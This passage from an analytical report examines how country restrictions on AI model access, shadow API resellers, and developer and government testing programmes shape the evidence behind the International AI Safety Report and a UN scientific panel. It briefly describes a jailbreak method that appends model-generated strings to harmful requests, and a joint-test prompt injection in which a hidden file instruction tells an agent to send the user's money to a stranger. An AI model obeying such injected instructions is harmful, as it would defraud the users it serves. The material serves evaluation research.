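The audit tested only three of the 17 services, so the 45.83% failure rate may not hold for the other 14. It also didn't test Claude, the model with the strictest rules on who may use it, and the results are about a year old.

Wu and colleagues more recently tested 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Nine gave significantly different answers from the official API for at least one model. Seven of those nine were among the ten services that undercut official prices, but this could be chance (p = 0.07), and the earlier audit found no link between price and lost accuracy. The tests also miss some cheating. In simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, secretly answered a quarter of the questions meant for GPT-6 Astra, the tests flagged a difference only 4% of the time. Wu's team chose services with English websites that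 accept cards or PayPal, and these may differ a good deal from the services that researchers in China use.

It is also unclear how much of the demand comes from regional restrictions. Shadow APIs are often cheaper than official ones, and some researchers in supported countries presumably use them to save money. The high share of authors in China suggests that restrictions account for some of the demand, but authors there write a large share of the papers at these conferences anyway.

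The price lists give limited evidence of why people use these services. Service H charged 9% more than the official price for every OpenAI and Google model in the audit, so its customers weren't saving money on those models. They may have wanted access from an unsupported region, or a service that accepts Alipay and WeChat. All three services also sold DeepSeek's models, which people in China can use without a foreign reseller, and service E charged five times the official price for them. Some customers may prefer to use one account for every model.

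### Open-weight models

A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers knows which model is answering, but running the largest open models takes hardware that many universities don't have. A laboratory that rents the model from a reseller loses much of that certainty. DeepSeek publishes its weights, yet four of the six DeepSeek endpoints in the audit failed the identity check.

For some questions, an open model works as well as a closed one, or better. Researchers can use an open model to find out whether a benchmark contains faulty questions, whether two graders agree, or how much a small change in wording affects a score. They can also use open models to test claims about what is already available to everyone, as Anthropic did with Kimi K2.7 in June.

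Researchers can also develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. For one of its jailbreaks, Zhang's team used a small Llama model to generate strings of text, added them to harmful requests, and sent the combined prompts to GPT-5 mini and the others. An excluded researcher could generate the strings at home but would need access to the closed models to test them.

Researchers can't test an open model in place of a closed one when the claim is about the closed model itself, such as how often GPT-6 Astra refuses a request. Claims about dangerous capabilities are a partial exception. If a weaker open model can carry out a certain attack, a developer's claim that its stronger model can too is more believable. If the open model fails, though, the stronger one may still succeed.

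Even general lessons about testing may not carry over. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on cyber tests of two unnamed open models. Allowing more than a million tokens per attempt barely improved their results. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder benchmark, but doubling its allowance made little difference. A tester who took a million tokens as a sensible limit would have badly underestimated Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens in UK AISI's longer test.

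### Co-authors in supported countries

Zhang and colleagues suggest that co-authors in supported countries run the official queries. A team in Wuhan could write 1,000 prompts, send them to a colleague in Seoul and receive the complete logs. Unlike the reseller's customers, the team would know which model produced the responses, provided it trusted the colleague.

The arrangement cannot include sharing the account, which OpenAI forbids. Sending a colleague finished results is ordinary scientific practice and seems unlikely to count as account sharing. But if the Seoul researcher set up a program that forwarded every question from Wuhan to the model and immediately returned the answer, she would be running something very like a shadow API. An American with a partner in Iran must also consider sanctions.

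This works well for benchmarks and refusal rates, where the team can fix its questions in advance, but poorly for finding new jailbreaks, because each attempt depends on how the model answered the last one and someone in another time zone has to send it. The co-author also takes on most of the risk, because her account sends the harmful requests and she may lose it.

There seems to be no good count of how often scientists work this way. Coauthors in Wuhan and Seoul, for example, don't usually report who ran the model.

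### Developers' research programmes

OpenAI gives researchers free access in two forms, both limited to people in countries it already serves. One is the Researcher Access Program, which, according to its FAQ, offers up to $1,000 in API credits for studies of responsible deployment, risk and social effects. The credits cover only publicly available models.

At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-5 in 2025, $1,000 would buy nearly 180,000 simple test questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length, though charges for reasoning tokens would reduce that number considerably. The same amount would pay for only about six runs of the network attack that UK AISI gave to GPT-6.2 Astra.

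Delay is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check a new model. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and usually delivers the credits four to six weeks after a review. A researcher who wanted to test GPT-6 Astra but missed the September 2026 review would get her credits in early 2027, after GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The program doesn't exempt her from OpenAI's usage policy, so if OpenAI suspends her account because her safety tests look like abuse, she has to appeal.

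The second offer is for the ChatGPT app. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which expanded on 23 November 2026, an approved academic gets three free Plus subscriptions for up to a year, including two for collaborators, who can be at other institutions. The academic must work in one of seven listed fields, which include physics and computer science but not law or the social sciences. The subscriptions are useful only for spot checks. OpenAI also reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT, which could make some uneasy about using a free subscription to look for faults in it.

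These programmes might draw some researchers in supported countries away from shadow APIs by making official access more affordable, but they don't help the team in Wuhan, where official access is restricted.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Researchers can also rely on a public body to run tests for them. Some government testers belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

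The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the pilot as a proof of concept. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

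The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and its results were published in July 2025. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the cyber tests used software from CAISI, the US testing body.

Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might open a file for its user and find a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

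Singapore ran the main tests. The other institutes translated the tasks, reviewed the agents' work in their languages and marked each result pass or fail. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks. This let testers who never operated the models do the work that needed a native speaker. The languages included Persian, Hindi and Telugu, whose speakers live mostly in countries outside the network.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller agent, an open model, averaged 23%. These figures reflect more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

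The comparison of languages is weak as well. Each agent attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so the scores are uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and some translation errors broke the tools. The agents scored slightly higher in English overall, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model.

The exercise produced better evidence about automated grading. Two other models graded the same results, and their grades differed from the human markers' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the model. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, a model described the agent beginning a harmful task but graded the result as an outright refusal. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relied on automated grading would be least able to trust it in the languages where the institute had the fewest people to check the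 grades.

In the cyber half, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the two open models on the same two sets of hacking tasks, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also records. They varied the prompts, the tools and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, which is a good reason to distrust a cyber score from a single benchmark.

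Seah and colleagues say the aim was to improve testing methods rather than to rate models, and they identify the models only as A to F. The exercise therefore can't confirm or refute any developer's published claim. The network has continued to focus on methods. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego to discuss automated evaluation, and NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would use such discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. A linguist in Tehran can learn from the third exercise how to test an agent in Persian, but not how well Claude or ChatGPT would perform.

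## What the restrictions mean for international assessments of AI

Most governments have no institute of their own that can test frontier models. Their officials can turn instead to international assessments, in which experts from many countries weigh the published evidence. The two main ones in 2026 are the International AI Safety Report and the work of a new United Nations panel. Neither involves testing models, so restrictions on access affect them mainly through the research they draw on.

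### Who writes the two assessments

The Safety Report began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. A team of 33 wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February 2026.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated an expert to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The United States did not, though many of the report's writers work at American universities. The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers decide what goes in the report. According to the UK government's membership page for the report, panel members also promote the findings in their own countries.

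UK AISI helps run the report's secretariat, but this doesn't give the writers the institute's access to models, because their job is to synthesise existing research. Eighteen companies reviewed a draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese AI developer did.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Individuals applied to join it, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. The panel synthesises existing research, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

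The panel has two members from China and one each from Iran and Russia, three of the countries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude. But nationality doesn't reliably indicate access. Hoda Heidari, the Iranian member, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and can use models that a professor in Tehran cannot. Other members come from the private sector and may have access through their employers.

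The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July. The panel's members wrote it in about six weeks, using figures through May, so the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came too late to affect its evidence.

The two assessments overlap a good deal. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least three other panel members contributed to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for its warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A point that appears in both documents therefore doesn't count as two independent findings.

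### From a blocked account to a sentence in a report

Suppose a developer publishes a low failure rate for harmful requests, but the model fails much more often in Persian. If sanctions stop a university in Tehran from testing this and no Persian-speaking group abroad tests it either, the assessment's writers will have no paper to cite on it. They can cite the developer's figure with a warning or leave the subject out. An Iranian reviewer might suspect that the figure is wrong, but would have no published evidence to cite against it.

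Each step in that example is plausible, but the whole chain is an inference. Nobody appears to have documented a country restriction changing a sentence in either assessment. Such a case would be hard to find, because the change would result from a study that researchers never ran.

The size of the effect should depend on how many groups can still test the model. OpenAI's country list leaves thousands of capable groups with access, and most benchmarks need only one competent group. An approved list such as the one for Mythos leaves a few hundred organisations, most of which want to fix their own software rather than publish evaluations. Assessments then have to rely on the developer, its partners and perhaps one or two government institutes. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, the assessments lost a likely source of independent evidence about the model at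 launch, even though neither assessment body had lost its own access.

### A cyber finding and the people who tested it

The Safety Report finds that AI systems' cyber capabilities have improved across several domains, at least in research settings. A chart supports this with scores on four benchmarks, whose data come from four papers:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
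| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in real software | University of California, Berkeley |
| Cybench | Solve professional hacking exercises | Stanford University |
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit software automatically | Alan Turing Institute, London |
| CyberSOCEval | Analyse how malware behaves | Meta and CrowdStrike |

Three of the four groups are American and one is British. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the British paper, is also on the Safety Report's writing team. Such overlap is common in scientific reviews because the people qualified to write them have usually done some of the research.

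This is a narrow group of countries, but the finding that scores were rising is fairly reliable. Outsiders can get the benchmarks, and a university in Delhi or São Paulo with API access could rerun them on the public models. A university in Wuhan could run them on open-weight models but would have no straightforward way to test Claude. The Wuhan university's absence is very unlikely to have changed the finding.

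A second claim in the same chapter rests on much thinner evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that an attacker used Anthropic's models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. The only source is Anthropic, which blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Chinese experts have an obvious reason to want to check this, but they can't, because the evidence is in Anthropic's account logs, which are secret. API access wouldn't reveal the logs, so experts in Boston can't check the claim either, and adding China to the supported-countries list wouldn't help.

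The Safety Report helps readers notice this kind of dependence by putting an asterisk beside any source that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The cyber chapter cites 92 sources, and 32 of them (35%) have an asterisk. The share is much higher among sources on what attackers are doing in the real world. Asterisks appear beside 11 of the 14 sources in a table of cyber threat trends, and beside all four sources for the statement that government-linked groups use AI to improve their cyber operations.

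A source marked with an asterisk can still be accurate, and some of these companies are reporting attacks on their customers rather than praising their own models. Developers and security companies see much more misuse than universities do, but they choose which cases to publish, and nobody outside can tell what they left out.

The evidence on biology depends even more on developers. One chart compares the best models with human experts on tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and all its data come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chapter's strongest evidence that AI helps novices comes from Anthropic, which compared people using a model without the relevant safeguards with people who had only the internet. Both groups did stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, and Anthropic reported that the model helped substantially. Earlier studies, which had few participants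 and used weaker models, found small effects or none.

The writers included Anthropic's conclusion but added their own judgement that the overall evidence was mixed and larger studies were needed. They had little independent evidence on which to base that judgement. An outside group that wanted to repeat the study would need a version of the model without safeguards, which even an ordinary customer in California can't get.

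### Mythos in the UN report

The Safety Report came out two months before Claude Mythos Preview. It concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. That conclusion was reasonable in February but out of date by December, when UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The UN panel was able to include Mythos and gave it a two-page box.

The box describes several flaws that the model found, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It also reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, up from 66.6% for earlier systems. The box cites Anthropic and Mozilla for what the model did. Mozilla is a separate organisation with its own engineers, but it was using Anthropic's model to find bugs, so neither source is a disinterested tester.

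The box doesn't cite UK AISI's April tests of Mythos Preview, which were better evidence. The panel does cite a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues at UK AISI on multi-step cyberattacks, but only as an example of a more realistic kind of test.

This case suggests that restricted access does not fully explain why the assessments depend on developers. UK AISI, a government tester, had access to the model, tested it and published the results, yet the panel's account still relied on Anthropic, the developer, and a partner. This may be partly because the panel had little time to write. Anthropic's announcement also had more striking examples than UK AISI's results.

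Readers without access to Mythos can check some of the box's claims. Firefox's code is public, so a programmer in Tehran or Havana can study the fixes. The panel writes that monthly security fixes rose by 1,000%, from about 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those figures work out to a rise of about 1,300% to 2,000%. Even a correct percentage wouldn't measure the model's ability, because the number of fixes also depends on how many engineers were looking.

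Anyone can get the 1,507 tasks used for the CyberGym score, but only an organisation with access to Mythos Preview could run the model on them.

### What the experts say about access

Both assessments acknowledge that outsiders know less than developers. Bengio and colleagues describe "access asymmetries" that make it harder for outsiders to replicate and scrutinise developers' work, and note that companies have internal models more capable than the public ones. They also explain why outside testing is useful. Third parties, who gave some models extra software to work with, reportedly drew out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured. Without access to the models, these testers could not have discovered that the earlier scores were too low.

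The United Nations panel writes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It says that most countries depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit, and it expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. In these passages, neither assessment addresses the geographic restrictions more directly than that. The other passages mostly contrast companies with everyone else, which puts American and Iranian universities in the same group.

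Ressa went further at the launch, saying that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share", according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the briefing. She added that the capacity to measure AI must exist outside the few countries that build it, "or the evidence base stays as concentrated as the technology".

This is direct testimony from a co-chair, but it supports a narrower point than it seems to. Ressa was answering a question about gaps in the evidence on jobs, the economy and the environment. She wanted statisticians and independent evaluators to have the access they need to measure those effects. They would need developers' usage data, which an API account in every country would not provide.

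At the same briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter asked about the June order, which had ended the night before, and why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio and Ressa replied that the panel does not make recommendations. Neither said that the order had hampered the panel's work, and it probably hadn't, because the panel's evidence stopped in May.

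Outside critics have focused on the developers' role. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel warns against developers assessing themselves but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It calls on the panel to explain how it corrects for this reliance. The Mythos box is a good example of the problem the paper describes.

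Tucker and colleagues give a weaker example when they object to the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models but doesn't sell them. METR needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, which may be what Tucker and colleagues mean by "developer-adjacent". But if the panel discounted every tester that needed a developer's cooperation, it would also have to discount UK AISI, and it would have very little left to read about the strongest models.

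The UN panel could at least use asterisks to mark claims that came from the companies, as the Safety Report does. This would not make the evidence more independent, but a minister in Nairobi, for example, could identify those claims at a glance.

### Chinese evaluations of American models

The restrictions haven't kept excluded researchers out of the assessments entirely. The UN panel says that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. One of the two papers it cites is *All Languages Matter* (2024), in which Wang, Tu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Tencent tested ChatGPT and other models. They worked in places that OpenAI didn't serve, yet the safety problem they found in an American model reached a UN report.

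However, the paper first appeared in October 2023, nine months before OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and Hong Kong. Assessments cite work from the previous few years, so the block in 2024 and an ownership rule in 2025 might not noticeably reduce citations of China-based researchers' studies of closed American models until 2027 or later. Counting such studies in each new edition would test this prediction.

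Chinese institutions have continued to evaluate frontier models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. In July 2025 the laboratory published a technical report applying the framework to Chinese and American models, including versions of GPT and Claude. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains its own set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench.

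Restrictions can weaken the credibility of such a study even when they don't prevent it, because readers may doubt which American models were tested. In July 2025, Microsoft could have supplied GPT officially, but Claude was not available in mainland China. If a Chinese laboratory used a reseller, the shadow API audit gives readers good reason to ask which model actually answered. The results could still be correct, but a careful reviewer would want to know how the laboratory got access before citing a refusal rate, and a laboratory that evaded a developer's rules has a reason not to describe this in detail.

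None of the cyber and biology evidence traced above comes from these Chinese evaluations. Timing is enough to explain why the newest work is missing. Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework came out on 19 July 2026, after both international assessments, so neither could have used it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November paper, cites both assessments as well as ForesightSafety Bench and version 2.0. The 2025 work may also be missing because of language, unfamiliarity or doubts about its quality.

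Chinese experts can also influence the Safety Report without supplying test results. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of the 33 writers. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are senior advisers, and China's nominee sits on the advisory panel. They can challenge an argument, point out a missing paper or object to a careless sentence about China, but they are less able to report that they ran a developer's test and got a different result.

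British and American testers have better access to Chinese models than Chinese testers have to American ones. The British and American government institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. An international assessment can therefore compare a Chinese developer's claims with results from rival countries more easily than it can an American developer's claims. Chinese developers get more scrutiny, but their claims may also end up better supported.

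### Does a reviewer need access?

One objection is that an assessment reviews existing research, so reviewers don't need access to the models themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, doesn't run its own weather stations. A good reviewer of AI research compares studies, looks for weak methods and notices when a conclusion goes beyond the data, and someone in Havana can do all of this without using the restricted models.

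Some errors in the assessments, such as the mistaken Firefox percentage, support the objection. The Safety Report's summary of its cyber chapter contains another. It says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition and placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The chapter itself attributes the 77% to the final of a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the competitors used AI systems. The summary seems to have merged two contests. Careful reading revealed this error, and access to even the best model would not have helped.

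So neither body needs a special API account. The comparison with climate science fails for a different reason. Thousands of weather stations in many countries record temperature, and their owners aren't selling what they measure. For an unreleased or restricted AI model, a reviewer may have only one set of measurements of its abilities, taken by the company that built it. Even a very good reviewer then has no second set to compare it with. Restrictions matter much more to the assessments when they reduce the number of independent measurements from a few to one or none than when they reduce it from fifty to forty.

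### Cost and skill as the larger barrier

A different objection is that a lack of money, computing power and trained staff excludes far more countries than access rules do. This is clearly right by a simple count. OpenAI's API list has 188 countries and territories, but the United Nations panel reports that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. It adds that even most governments in rich countries lack the technical staff they need.

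Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated experts to the Safety Report's panel, and scientists there can use the public American models. Yet none of the cyber or biology evidence traced above came from these countries. If access were the main obstacle to producing such evidence, they should be contributing more of it.

Ethiopia is a similar case, with official access to OpenAI's and Google's APIs but not Anthropic's. The UN panel describes serious errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers. In one case, "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". The study behind this finding was led from the University of California, Berkeley. A single study can't show that money was the reason it was led from abroad, and northern Ethiopia had also been through a war and a long internet shutdown. But official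 API access was evidently not enough to produce the research locally.

Research does happen where there is money and a local partner. The panel cites the positive response of health workers in Rwanda to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and later studies in Kenya where similar clinical support in English improved outcomes. These studies tested whether a tool helps in a particular clinic, which is probably more useful to a health ministry than a second check of a model's hacking score. Poorer countries may contribute little to the evidence on frontier risks partly because their researchers have more urgent questions.

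Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers cannot afford to replicate one. Testing a finished model is far cheaper. Even for UK AISI's hardest network attack, running the model was cheap compared with building the network, so finding skilled people is probably a bigger obstacle to testing than the price of queries.

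However, counting countries understates the effect of the access rules, because one of the few countries they exclude is China. Researchers there can't officially open an ordinary API account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The UN panel reports that institutions outside the United States produced 48 notable AI models in 2025, and 35 of them came from China. Producing models is only a rough measure of the ability to test other people's models, but by that measure China has almost three-quarters of the skill outside the United States.

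If the three developers opened their APIs to every country, the next assessments would probably contain little new evidence from Cuba or Syria, at least for a few years, but might contain a good deal more from China. Evidence about Mythos would hardly change, because a laboratory in Kenya or Germany would still need Anthropic's approval to use it.

Access and skill also affect each other. The UN panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes, and mentions cheaper API access and computing credits as possible ways to support local developers. But OpenAI limits its research credits to places it already serves. An institute is also hard to justify if a foreign company or government can cut off the models it was set up to test. A small country deciding whether to fund testers has to consider that Washington could issue another order like the one in June.
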